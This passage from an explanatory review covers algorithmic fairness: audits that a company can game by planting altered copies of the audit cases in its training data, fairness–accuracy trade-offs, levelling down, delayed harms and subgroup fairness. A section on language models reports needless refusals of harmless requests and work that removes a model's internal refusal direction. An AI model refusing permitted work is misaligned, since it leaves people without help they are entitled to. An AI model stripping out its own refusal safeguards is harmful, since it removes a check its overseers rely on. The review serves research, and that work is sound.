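All these methods can confirm that a company followed a procedure on certain data, but the company may have chosen the data to mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an insurer that wants to deny claims could pass an accuracy audit. If the insurer knows the audit cases in advance, it can add them to its training data with the correct answers and surround each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained honestly on this data gets the audit cases right and denies nearly everything else, and every proof about its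 training is valid.

In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same population. Another version of the attack produced models that showed almost no gap between men and women in the audit but almost the largest possible gap in use. Standard statistical tests regularly failed to detect the false training data. The evidence is strongest for decision trees and preliminary for XGBoost and neural networks. The team found six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT.

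In an accuracy or fairness audit, the company should commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data, so that it cannot tailor the model to them. For example, an auditor who wants an error rate of at most 10% could test the model on 10,000 new cases and pass it if it gets no more than 12% wrong. A model with a true error rate above 14% would then have less than a 0.1% chance of passing. This resembles a Seldonian safety test, except that the auditor supplies the data. The auditor needs new data for each audit because the company sees the old cases. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) generates test data in a way that neither side can manipulate. For an XGBoost model with 100 trees and 10,000 test cases, the proof took 42 seconds.

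*Confidential-DPproof*, by Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, presents a way to certify that a company trained its model with differential privacy. But the company could still weaken one patient's protection by copying their record, because the limit on privacy loss (ε) adds up across copies, and new test data doesn't solve this problem. Luck and colleagues suggest having every patient sign their own record so that the company can't duplicate it, but they leave an efficient design to future work.

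A proof also takes the fairness measure as given, so a valid one doesn't show that the company chose the right measure.

Finally, a certificate for a sealed model doesn't show that the company uses that model. Confidential-PROFITT can rule out a swapped model only with a separate proof for each later decision. OATH checks a sample of decisions instead, but it finds violations only after the company has made those decisions. Proving every answer used to be far too slow for most services. Franzese and colleagues report that proving one query to a large image network takes about nine minutes. Speeds are improving quickly. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves the output of a language model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens per second on a single graphics processor.

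## How much accuracy the constraints cost

Equalizing approval rates lowered the lender's accuracy by three percentage points, whether it constrained training or moved its thresholds afterwards. Researchers disagree about how typical such a loss is. Some have proved that any model meeting a certain fairness definition must make a minimum number of errors. Others, working on real public programmes, have found losses too small to detect.

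### What the theorems rule out

The best-known proofs concern conflicts between fairness definitions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied the COMPAS dispute at about the same time as Kleinberg and colleagues, but looked at decisions rather than scores. For any group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. v is the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses.

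In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If v and m were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

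Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their fairness conditions conflict even when a score only has to meet them approximately. A score can come close to meeting all of them only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Equal base rates don't guarantee a useful model, because giving everyone the same score would then satisfy every condition without distinguishing anyone.

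These results show which definitions can hold together, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

In group A, 67% would repay, and in group B, 46% would. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share q of both groups. The lender must then be wrong about at least |0.67 − q| of group A and |q − 0.46| of group B, because the share approved differs from the share who would repay by that amount. The two error rates add up to at least 0.67 − 0.46, or 0.21, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10.5% or more. If the lender permits a 10-point gap in approval rates, the minimum total falls to 0.11.

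With equal approval rates, the lender's error rates are 27% for group A and 24% for group B, a total of 0.51. Without the constraint, the error rates are 21% and 24%, a total of 0.45. Both totals are far above the minimum because the lender's score predicts poorly, so the bound doesn't explain the three-point loss in accuracy. The bound matters more for a lender who predicts well.

| Requirement | Accuracy with the three score bands | Accuracy with perfect foresight |
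|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 100% |
| Equalized odds | 74.7% | 100% |
| Demographic parity | 74.5% | 89.5% |

As predictions improve, equalized odds eventually stops reducing accuracy. Demographic parity reduces it more, because a lender who could predict every outcome would have to refuse 21 people in group A who would repay, approve 21 in group B who would default, or do some of each.

Zhao and Gordon also point out that their bound, unlike overall accuracy, counts both groups equally. Overall accuracy can therefore fall only slightly even when accuracy for a small group falls a lot. If B made up only 5% of applicants, the lender could put all 21 points of error on B and lose about one point of overall accuracy.

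### Programmes with a fixed budget

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tests for the trade-off in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of people. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model chose 500 people for mental health outreach based on their risk of returning to jail. In San Jose, a model chose apartment buildings for safety inspections, and in El Salvador, one chose 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. In the fourth setting, a model used public data from a crowdfunding site to choose 1,000 classroom appeals that might need help.

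The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted problem. They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates, the standard that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. In ordinary models, the disparity in these rates ranged from 50% in favour of white people in Kansas to as much as 250% among the students.

Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later period. Fairness improved substantially in all four settings, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point. In Kansas, ordinary models had reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people in need. The adjustment made the two rates nearly equal.

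This is good evidence because the models had to predict outcomes in a later period, and three of the four projects came from partnerships with government agencies. However, the study tested corrections after training rather than constraints during it. The researchers judged one method of constrained training unsuitable for selecting a fixed number of people.

A fixed budget may itself explain much of the result. Suppose the lender could afford only 50 loans. It would lend only to people in the High band, which contains 50 applicants from A and 20 from B. Choosing among these 70 at random would give loans to about 48% of A's repayers and 28% of B's. Choosing 30 from A and 20 from B would change those shares to 40% and 39%. The lender can expect 45 of the 50 borrowers to repay either way, so the fairer choice does not reduce expected accuracy.

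With a finer score, the swap would reduce accuracy slightly, but the people moving on and off the list would still have similar chances of repaying. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, though they did not test it. Near the top of a ranking, where true cases are common in every group, a small change in thresholds can remove a large disparity.

### Equally accurate models

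The lender with 50 loans can choose borrowers in many ways that are equally accurate but differ in fairness. The same is true of trained models, and researchers call this model multiplicity. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a developer who trains a model without considering fairness is unlikely to have found the fairest of the equally accurate ones by luck. With some effort, the developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate, although finding the least discriminatory one is hard.

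*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) asks how much disparity a developer can remove by searching the equally accurate models instead of picking one arbitrarily. The answer will vary by task, and the reduction may not be enough. In the Kansas project, every ordinary model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained had a significant disparity, so they would have needed the separate thresholds even if they had chosen the fairest model.

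A search could also go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which the developer keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity from the next model is worth the cost of training it.

A model picked as the fairest of many candidates needs to be tested again on new data. If 100 models all had a true gap of 10 points, and chance shifted each measured gap independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the fairest-looking model would show a gap of about 5 points on average. Its gap among new applicants would average 10 points.

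Multiplicity also makes some people's outcomes depend on an arbitrary choice of model, an effect that accuracy doesn't reveal. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, measured the share of people whose predictions changed between models of similar accuracy. On a standard income dataset, it was 17% for ordinary training, 30% for a method aimed at demographic parity and 47% for adversarial debiasing. Two developers could use the same fairness method and report the same accuracy, yet their models could give different predictions for a large share of people.

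### When the records are wrong

All these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a constraint can look costly while it is actually correcting mistakes.

Suppose the lender had wrongly recorded some late payers in group B as defaulters but had recorded those in A correctly. In B's Middle band, 18 of the 30 people would repay, but the records show only 13. A model that can identify B by postcode would learn from these records to refuse the band, and would then approve 80% of A and 20% of B. If the developer limited the gap in approval rates to 30 percentage points, the model could comply with the least loss of accuracy, measured against the records, by approving B's Middle band.

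| Decision for B's Middle band | Correct according to the records | Correct in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, without the constraint | 17 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Approve, with the constraint | 13 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Across all 200 applicants, measured accuracy falls by two points and true accuracy rises by three. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) argues more generally that when training data are biased, a fairness constraint can keep the algorithm from fitting the bias too closely.

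Testing the idea requires two sets of outcomes for the same people, which few datasets have. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one that covers 856 school students. They trained models on people's guesses about how well each student would do, then scored the models against the students' actual results. By that measure, the constraints, which usually reduce accuracy, increased it. *ABCFair* cautions that such datasets are small and that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

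*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies a related argument to COMPAS. It concludes that because the model relies on imprecise predictors, fairness constraints don't reduce the kind of accuracy that matters there, so a drop in measured accuracy may not be a loss.

The choice of constraint still matters. In the example, equal opportunity would have protected B less than a limit on approval rates, because it would have counted only the 13 recorded repayers. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that thresholds set for demographic parity were more robust than the alternatives when outcomes in real datasets were wrongly labelled. None of the definitions it examined was reliably robust when the features were wrong, as when a lender underestimates one group's income.

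A developer can't assume that the records are biased in a convenient direction. If only 13 people in that band would really repay, approving the band lowers true accuracy by two points. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs evidence about how the lender produced its records.

### What recent benchmarks found

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest comparisons. They paired 44 tabular datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 tasks, then trained seven fairness methods and an ordinary model five times on each task, for a total of 5,440 models.

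A large share of the interventions changed the accuracy or fairness score by 0.01 or less. When a method had a larger effect, it usually improved fairness and reduced accuracy. The average loss of accuracy across all tasks would therefore be misleadingly low, because it would include many cases where the method did almost nothing. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably between tasks.

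The choice of model can affect the loss of accuracy as much as the choice of task. On one dataset in Narla's tests, accuracy fell by one percentage point with one model and 15.9 with another, for nearly the same gain in parity. Narla corrected decisions after training, so this variation isn't unique to constrained training.

Tan, Hu and Zhang compared methods on seven image datasets in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), tuning each method separately and averaging five runs. Most fairness methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. The table shows four of their results for recognising wavy hair in photographs of men and women. Higher fairness scores mean smaller differences between men and women.

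| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity score | Equalized odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| Random alterations to training images | 86.7% | 67.4 | 81.7 |
| GapReg, a penalty on the gap | 85.6% | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| MCDP, another penalty on the gap | 80.3% | 93.1 | 89.6 |

One penalty greatly improved equalized odds and lowered accuracy by about a point. The other brought the model much closer to demographic parity but lowered accuracy by more than six points. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which fairness definition a developer chooses and how strictly the model has to meet it.

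Tan and colleagues recommend trying random alterations first, because this method improved accuracy on all seven datasets without any fairness constraint. It also raised or maintained the accuracy of the worst-served group every time. But the accuracy gap between groups widened slightly on five of the seven. Some people would prefer these accuracy gains to a smaller gap, and others would not.

Ganesh and colleagues attribute benchmarks' frequent disagreement about the best method to differences in training settings. The HSIC method came first in an earlier comparison that tested only one group of settings. When Ganesh and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate and network design, other methods did equally well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the previously successful methods failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing did comparatively well. Once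 they tuned every method, several offered similar trade-offs on almost every dataset.

Random variation between training runs is another problem. A developer sets a number called the seed, which controls random choices such as the starting weights. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech model that differed only in the seed. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as widely as expected from a single run's margin of error.

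*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), by contrast, found that differences between random seeds were small compared with differences between methods on every dataset except one, which had only 400 test records. Seeds probably matter most when a group is small or the methods being compared perform similarly.

In the benchmark on US Census data by Kliachkin and colleagues, the smoothed augmented Lagrangian had an error rate 1.4 percentage points higher than ordinary training. The error rate of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across ten runs, so the results are only weak evidence of a difference between the two methods. The plain version's error rate was 3.5 points higher, which is too large a difference to dismiss as variation between runs.

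Computing time also varies. In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, fairness methods took between 0% and about 60% longer than ordinary training, whereas Cruz and Hardt measured a tenfold increase for exponentiated gradient. Tuning can add more computing time than either, and Tan and colleagues used over 10,000 hours of graphics processor time for their full benchmark. For methods that combine group fairness with similar treatment of similar individuals, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* found only one study that systematically analysed fairness, accuracy and computing requirements together.

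### What principles cost a language model

Training a language model on principles could weaken its general abilities, make its answers less helpful or make it refuse harmless requests. No single accuracy score covers all three effects, so each needs its own measurement.

Researchers call the first loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The result depends on which earlier version counts as "before". If a model scores 60 after pre-training, 70 after learning to follow instructions and 68 after safety training, the tax is 2 points compared with the instruction-trained version and −8 points compared with the pre-trained version.

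*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a different baseline to compare the loss of accuracy across languages. It takes finished models from four open families, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and removes the internal direction that drives refusals while leaving most other abilities intact. Comparing each model with its altered copy shows how much the refusal mechanism reduces accuracy. The comparison would miss any ability that the original safety training had damaged, since removing refusals wouldn't restore it.

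Recent work gives less reason to treat the alignment tax as unavoidable, as older discussions often did. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixed synthetic alignment data into pre-training and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, because developers are less likely to adopt a method that complicates their existing training. Open Character Training, which is closer to the methods companies use for constitutions, also left most benchmark scores nearly unchanged, though only in small models.

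*EvalSafetyGap*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that the size of the trade-off depends on how developers train and test the model. It recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and task performance together instead of assuming a loss.

Helpfulness is harder to compare because a model that refuses to help with a crime is less helpful by design. A fair test would count only requests that the principles allow. The large gains in helpfulness from Safe RLHF are also hard to interpret because Safe RLHF started with Alpaca-7B, a weak model with much room to improve.

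Needless refusals can be a serious problem even when general test scores don't change. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest, it makes 98 justified refusals and 999 needless ones. Reducing the second rate to 0.1% would cut the needless refusals to about 100. When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many more people than the justified refusals do.

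Developers therefore need to test models on harmless requests that look suspicious as well as on harmful ones. OpenAI's o1 beat other models on both in the company's results, which show that a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests.

Some methods also use more computation for each answer. In Bell and colleagues' tests, checking and revising a draft against written principles took more than twice as many tokens as simple prompting.

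Developers also cannot count on a larger model to remove unfairness. Tan and colleagues tested image-and-text models without any fairness training. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 75.8% in the 27-billion-parameter version, but the average accuracy gap between groups also rose, from 2.1 to 3.2 points.

### When to expect a large cost

For a yes-or-no decision, a simple formula accounts for much of this variation. If p is a person's chance of repaying, reversing the most accurate decision about them loses |2p − 1| correct decisions on average. The total cost is therefore

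loss of accuracy = (sum of |2p − 1| over the reversed decisions) / (number of applicants)

For the 30 people in A's Middle band, who each have a 60% chance of repaying, the sum is 30 × 0.2, or 6 correct decisions out of 200, which is the lender's loss of three percentage points. The loss would have been 0.3 points if their chance of repaying had been 51%, and 12 points if it had been 90%.

A constraint greatly reduces accuracy when it reverses many decisions about which the model was rightly confident. Demographic parity does this when base rates differ widely between groups and the model predicts well. Equalized odds can also greatly reduce accuracy when the model predicts much less well for one group, because the other group's decisions have to become equally inaccurate. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in that situation and in programmes with bigger budgets, where equalising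 the groups may take larger changes to the thresholds.

A constraint is likely to reduce accuracy very little when the gap is already small, the limit is loose, or the affected people have nearly the same chance of the outcome. The lender loses no accuracy under a 30-point limit because its ordinary rule already meets it. Each further 10-point reduction in the limit lowers accuracy by about one point. A developer can estimate the loss before training a constrained model by checking how many people's decisions would have to change and how close their scores are to the threshold.

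Sometimes the developer can avoid the trade-off by improving the model for the group it serves worst. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that the trade-off is inevitable in theory only if accuracy for that group can't be improved. It cites projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. The lender might gain more from better information about B's applicants than from any choice of algorithm.

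The formula covers only requirements that change decisions. It doesn't apply to private training, which probably greatly reduced VaultGemma's recall of facts, or to built-in concepts, which reduced Steerling-8B's accuracy only a little. A developer who combines several such requirements has to measure their combined effect on accuracy, because if a model learns less about a small group, making it fair may also reduce its accuracy more.

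## Whether a satisfied constraint serves the moral aim

A loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if the constraint helps the people it is meant to help. Some critics think constraints often fail at this because developers treat ethics as a property of code. In their view, a constraint on a lender's model covers only part of what makes the lender fair, because fairness depends on everything the lender does, including how its staff use the model's score and what happens to the people they refuse.

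### The institution around the model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues, who have worked on fair machine learning, make this case in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, rather than to the tools inside them. Computer scientists learn to describe software only by its inputs and outputs, a habit called abstraction that leaves the rest of the system out of view. The paper describes five mistakes, or traps, that result from this habit. A tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial can illustrate all five.

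The framing trap is the mistake of assessing a tool without considering the people who act on its output. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70% of defendants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they also detain 10% of the people recommended for release in one group and 30% in the other. The court then releases 63% of the first group and 49% of the second, a gap of 14 percentage points, even though the tool still meets its constraint.

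The portability trap is to move the tool to a court with different judges and local concerns. The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Law often depends on reasons and procedures. For example, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how the tool changes the court. Judges might start deferring to the score, or give more weight to whatever it measures. The solutionism trap is to assume that the solution must be a model. If defendants miss hearings because they are poor, the court might achieve more by helping them get to court.

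Selbst and colleagues advise developers to include at least one social element, such as judges' decisions, in the system they design and test, though they don't reject mathematical definitions. Their argument rests on examples and earlier sociology of technology, so it shows how a constraint can fail but not how often.

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined whether ethics toolkits help developers with this wider work. In May and June 2021 they searched research papers and Google, as a practitioner might, and found 57 candidates. They excluded 30, mostly because they did not concern AI, were meant for classrooms, only gave information or seemed little used. The remaining 27 included AIF360 and Fairlearn, and 16 of them came from technology companies. Each researcher closely read a third of the 27, and the three then grouped passages into themes.

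Most of the 27 toolkits supported technical work by individual developers and data scientists, even when their documentation described fairness as partly a social problem. Many recommended consulting people outside the company but gave little guidance on how to find them or how much influence they should have. Almost none explicitly discussed ethical theories. The toolkits also gave little guidance on power inside companies. One set of cards encouraged any team member to pause a project that felt wrong, but only one toolkit offered resources for workplace organising, which could give employees more power to insist on a pause.

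Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits support non-technical work, help users involve people without technical backgrounds, and treat ethics as a collective task. They chose the 27 toolkits for variety, so the proportions may not hold for toolkits in general. They studied the toolkits rather than their users, so they can't show whether developers treat the toolkits as a formality.

### Equality by making people worse off

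A model's own decisions can also satisfy a constraint without serving its aim. The lender equalized approval rates by refusing the 30 people in group A's Middle band, 18 of whom would have repaid, without approving any more people in group B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to it where the loss to the better-off group isn't needed to help anyone else. Their main example is an imaginary cancer-screening model that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can start by flagging more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some needless scans. If a gap remains when further flags would cause too many false alarms, the developer can close it only by flagging fewer white patients. This equalises the true positive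 rates by missing more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

Most fairness definitions require equality between groups without setting a level. A model satisfies demographic parity, for example, if it approves the same share of each group, whether that share is everyone, no one or anything in between. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that qualifies. Reversing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is least confident about it, and both groups contain such decisions. The most accurate solution therefore tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

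Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on income data with deeper decision trees and three fairness definitions. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. Reweighing in AIF360 had the same effect on German credit data. The disadvantaged groups gained in these tests, unlike group B in the lending example. Results for image models were more worrying in earlier research that their paper cites, where most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group.

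Developers can easily overlook such losses because fairness reports often give only the difference between groups. That difference is zero whether the lender approves 50% of each group or 80%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. If a benefit is scarce, one group may be able to gain only if another gets less. Levelling down can also be a form of protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the legal status of same-sex marriage was unresolved. Neither reason usually applies to cancer screening, where detecting one patient's cancer doesn't require missing another's.

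### What happens to people afterwards

Loans are less simple, because a loan can hurt the person who receives it. Of the 30 people refused in A's Middle band, 12 would have defaulted and damaged their credit scores. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, include this effect in a mathematical model of lending. Hardt, who helped to develop equalized odds, is one of the five authors. For each group, they calculate

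average change in credit score = Σ (share of group at each score) × (share of them approved) × (expected change for a borrower)

Suppose repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points, defaulting lowers it by 50, and refusal leaves it unchanged. On average, a High borrower gains 40 points, a Middle borrower gains 10 and a Low borrower loses 30. The lender could equalise approval rates at several levels:

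| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average change in A | Average change in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 50% | +23 | +11 | 77.5% |
| Parity at 50% | 50% | 50% | +20 | +11 | 74.5% |
| Parity at 80% | 80% | 80% | +23 | +2 | 68.5% |
| Parity at 100% | 100% | 100% | +17 | −4 | 56.5% |

No version of parity makes group B better off than it was without the constraint. Parity at 80% cuts B's average gain from 11 points to 2, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Approving everyone lowers B's average score, which they call active harm.

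The most accurate way to reach parity depends on the relative size of the groups. When the groups are equal in size, refusing A's Middle band loses a third as many correct decisions as lending to 30% of B from its Low band. If A has more than three times as many applicants as B, lending to B's Low band loses fewer correct decisions. A constraint is therefore most likely to lead to bad loans for a protected group when that group is small. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and a similar one for equal opportunity. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if, among applicants who would repay, the ordinary rule already approves a larger share of that group than of the other.

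Without a constraint, the lender in their model never causes active harm, assuming it approves only people who can expect to gain from a loan. This assumption is plausible because a default costs a bank far more than a repaid loan earns. Constraints compare more favourably when the lender underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, as in the earlier example of wrongly recorded defaults.

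The paper also reports that simulations using real credit scores from 2003 matched the theory. But the researchers had to assume how a loan would change each score, and they modelled only one round of lending. They proved that a fairness constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect, but they did not show that any lender's constraint has done so.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer who can predict these effects well should directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average improvement, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes ELF, a Seldonian algorithm whose guarantee covers long-term effects. Methods of this kind estimate delayed effects from data on what later happened to people, as *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. A developer therefore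 has to wait for that data, and some of the harm may occur in the meantime.

### Groups within groups

A constraint that helps a group on average can still fail many people in it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A model that approves every Black man and white woman but refuses every Black woman and white man satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, because it approves half of each race and half of each sex.

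Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define over a million combinations. Requiring fairness for every conceivable subgroup would also be impossible, since any imperfect model is unfair to the subgroup of people it misjudges. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes, and they give larger subgroups more weight. For false positive rates, the requirement is

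(share of everyone who is in the subgroup and has a negative outcome) × |subgroup's false positive rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is the largest violation the developer will accept. They prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, though common learning methods often manage it in practice.

Their remedy extends the game used by Agarwal and colleagues. One player, the auditor, searches for the subgroup that the models trained so far treat most unfairly. The other, the learner, trains a new model that balances errors against unfairness to all the subgroups the auditor has found. AIF360 includes a version called GerryFair.

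In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same team tested whether the problem arises without being contrived. On four datasets, they used Agarwal and colleagues' method to equalise false positive rates for each attribute separately, then searched for mistreated subgroups. On three of the datasets, that method left much more subgroup unfairness than the team's own. On the fourth, which covered law students, the separate constraints were almost enough to prevent it.

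Reducing the violations raised the error rate more on some datasets than on others. On data about violent crime in US communities, the worst violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. A violation of 0.026 could mean a difference of 26 percentage points in false positive rates for a subgroup with 10% of the population. On data about school students, removing the measured violation raised the error rate by only 2 percentage points.

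Kearns and colleagues measured all of this on the training records, and the school dataset covered only 396 students. Small subgroups contain few people, so the results could be considerably worse for new students. The search for subgroups can also miss some, but when the researchers exhaustively checked 400 subgroups using just two attributes, they found that the method had still reduced the worst violation about tenfold.

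### When the population changes

A model that is unfair to subgroups can become unfair to a whole group if the mix of applicants changes. When half the applicants are Black, the model that approves only Black men and white women approves 50% of each sex. If three-quarters were Black, the same model would no longer be fair by sex, because it would approve 75% of men and 25% of women.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers what happens when the share of people with a positive outcome changes within a group, but people with each outcome otherwise look the same as before. It proves that equalized odds still holds exactly, while other fairness definitions can fail. For example, the lender's model with parity approves 50% of each group, and within B it approves 78% of repayers and 26% of defaulters. If a recession cut the share of B who repay from 46% to 30%,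 the model would approve only about 42% of B, opening a gap of 8 points between the groups.

A constraint can fail in use even if the population stays the same. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies systems that first predict people's outcomes, then make decisions under a parity constraint. On real income data, the constraint appeared to remove the disparity when it was measured against predicted outcomes, but about a third remained when it was measured against true outcomes. Prediction error caused the remaining disparity, and the paper concludes that more data would not solve the problem.

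Measured fairness also depends on which records happen to be sampled. In one experiment in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), researchers drew 1,000 records from a credit dataset, trained a model and compared its measured fairness with its fairness on the full dataset. They did this 10,000 times, and the measurements varied widely. Their proposed audit calculates the worst unfairness across all populations within a set distance of the sample. This figure was usually higher than the true unfairness, so it gives an auditor a cautious estimate. The auditor still has to choose the distance.

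Other methods prepare during training for later changes in the data. Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm, is designed to guarantee fairness when the mix of groups changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compares it with other methods by reweighting the records in standard datasets to imitate a new population. At some fairness limits, as many as five of Shifty's ten runs returned no model. The comparison leaves those runs out, so it covers only the runs in which Shifty returned a model. Another approach, described in the 2024 survey of long-term fairness, is to predict how the data will change and retrain the model in advance.

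If the developer knows how the population the model will serve differs from the training data, correcting for that difference may be the best place to start. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model trained on data with 10% minority patients for a region where they make up 30%. Weighting each minority record by 3 and every other record by 0.78 would make the data match the region. Without this correction, a fairness constraint may seem to improve accuracy only because it compensates for the underrepresentation of minority patients.

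Selbst and colleagues argue that such methods still don't solve the portability trap, because they treat a new setting only as a change in the statistics of features and outcomes. For example, reweighting defendants cannot represent the fact that judges in a new court ignore the scores.

### How tool-builders respond

Many of the critics also build tools, and they often respond to a badly chosen constraint by designing a better one. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring every group to reach a minimum approval rate or true positive rate, which can't be met by lowering another group's rate. They tested this on income data, setting a separate threshold for each group and reporting results on the training data. As they raised the minimum, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the advantaged group's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell sharply at high minimums.

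Minimum rates suit some decisions better than others. If the lender had to approve at least 60% of each group, it would keep its decisions for A and approve ten more people from B's Low band, only two of whom would repay. Accuracy would fall to 74.5%, the same as with levelling down, and B's average gain in credit score would fall from 11 points to 8. A minimum true positive rate makes more sense in cancer screening, where a mistaken flag usually leads to a needless scan but a missed cancer can be fatal.

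Another response is to let the people affected choose the measure. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to assess a credit model. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight existing measures and helped each participant turn their ideas into a numerical test with a limit of their choosing. Software applied most of these tests to the model immediately, and the researchers programmed the rest during the session.

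The participants' ideas became more specific as they examined the features the model used. One wanted to check how often the model correctly identified good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past, a subgroup that a test for age or sex alone would miss. Participants wrote criteria for how the model should decide as well as for its results. For example, the software let them require that gender have no influence on the score.

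The study shows that people without technical training can produce usable criteria with help. But Luo and colleagues recruited participants through a university, and no real loans were at stake. Participants used their criteria to assess a model rather than train one. A lender who wanted to train a model on these criteria would need a way to choose between conflicting ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that training for accuracy alone is a moral choice. If a cancer affects fewer than 1% of people, a model that never predicts it is over 99% accurate but useless to every patient who has it. In the lending example, accuracy gives equal weight to refusing someone who would repay and lending to someone who would default. A developer who adds no constraint accepts that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

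This is a good reply to anyone who would drop the constraint and keep the model, but a weaker one to Selbst and colleagues, who want developers to consider using no model at all. They acknowledge, however, that judges and probation officers can be biased without a risk score. A court deciding whether to abandon its tool would therefore need evidence of how fairly its judges decide without one.

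## What studies of practitioners show about use

The disputes over accuracy and moral aims matter in practice only if developers use the tools. To find out whether they do, researchers have interviewed practitioners, searched public code and watched people try a toolkit for the first time. Their findings differ, partly because each method reaches different people.

### A review of 161 studies

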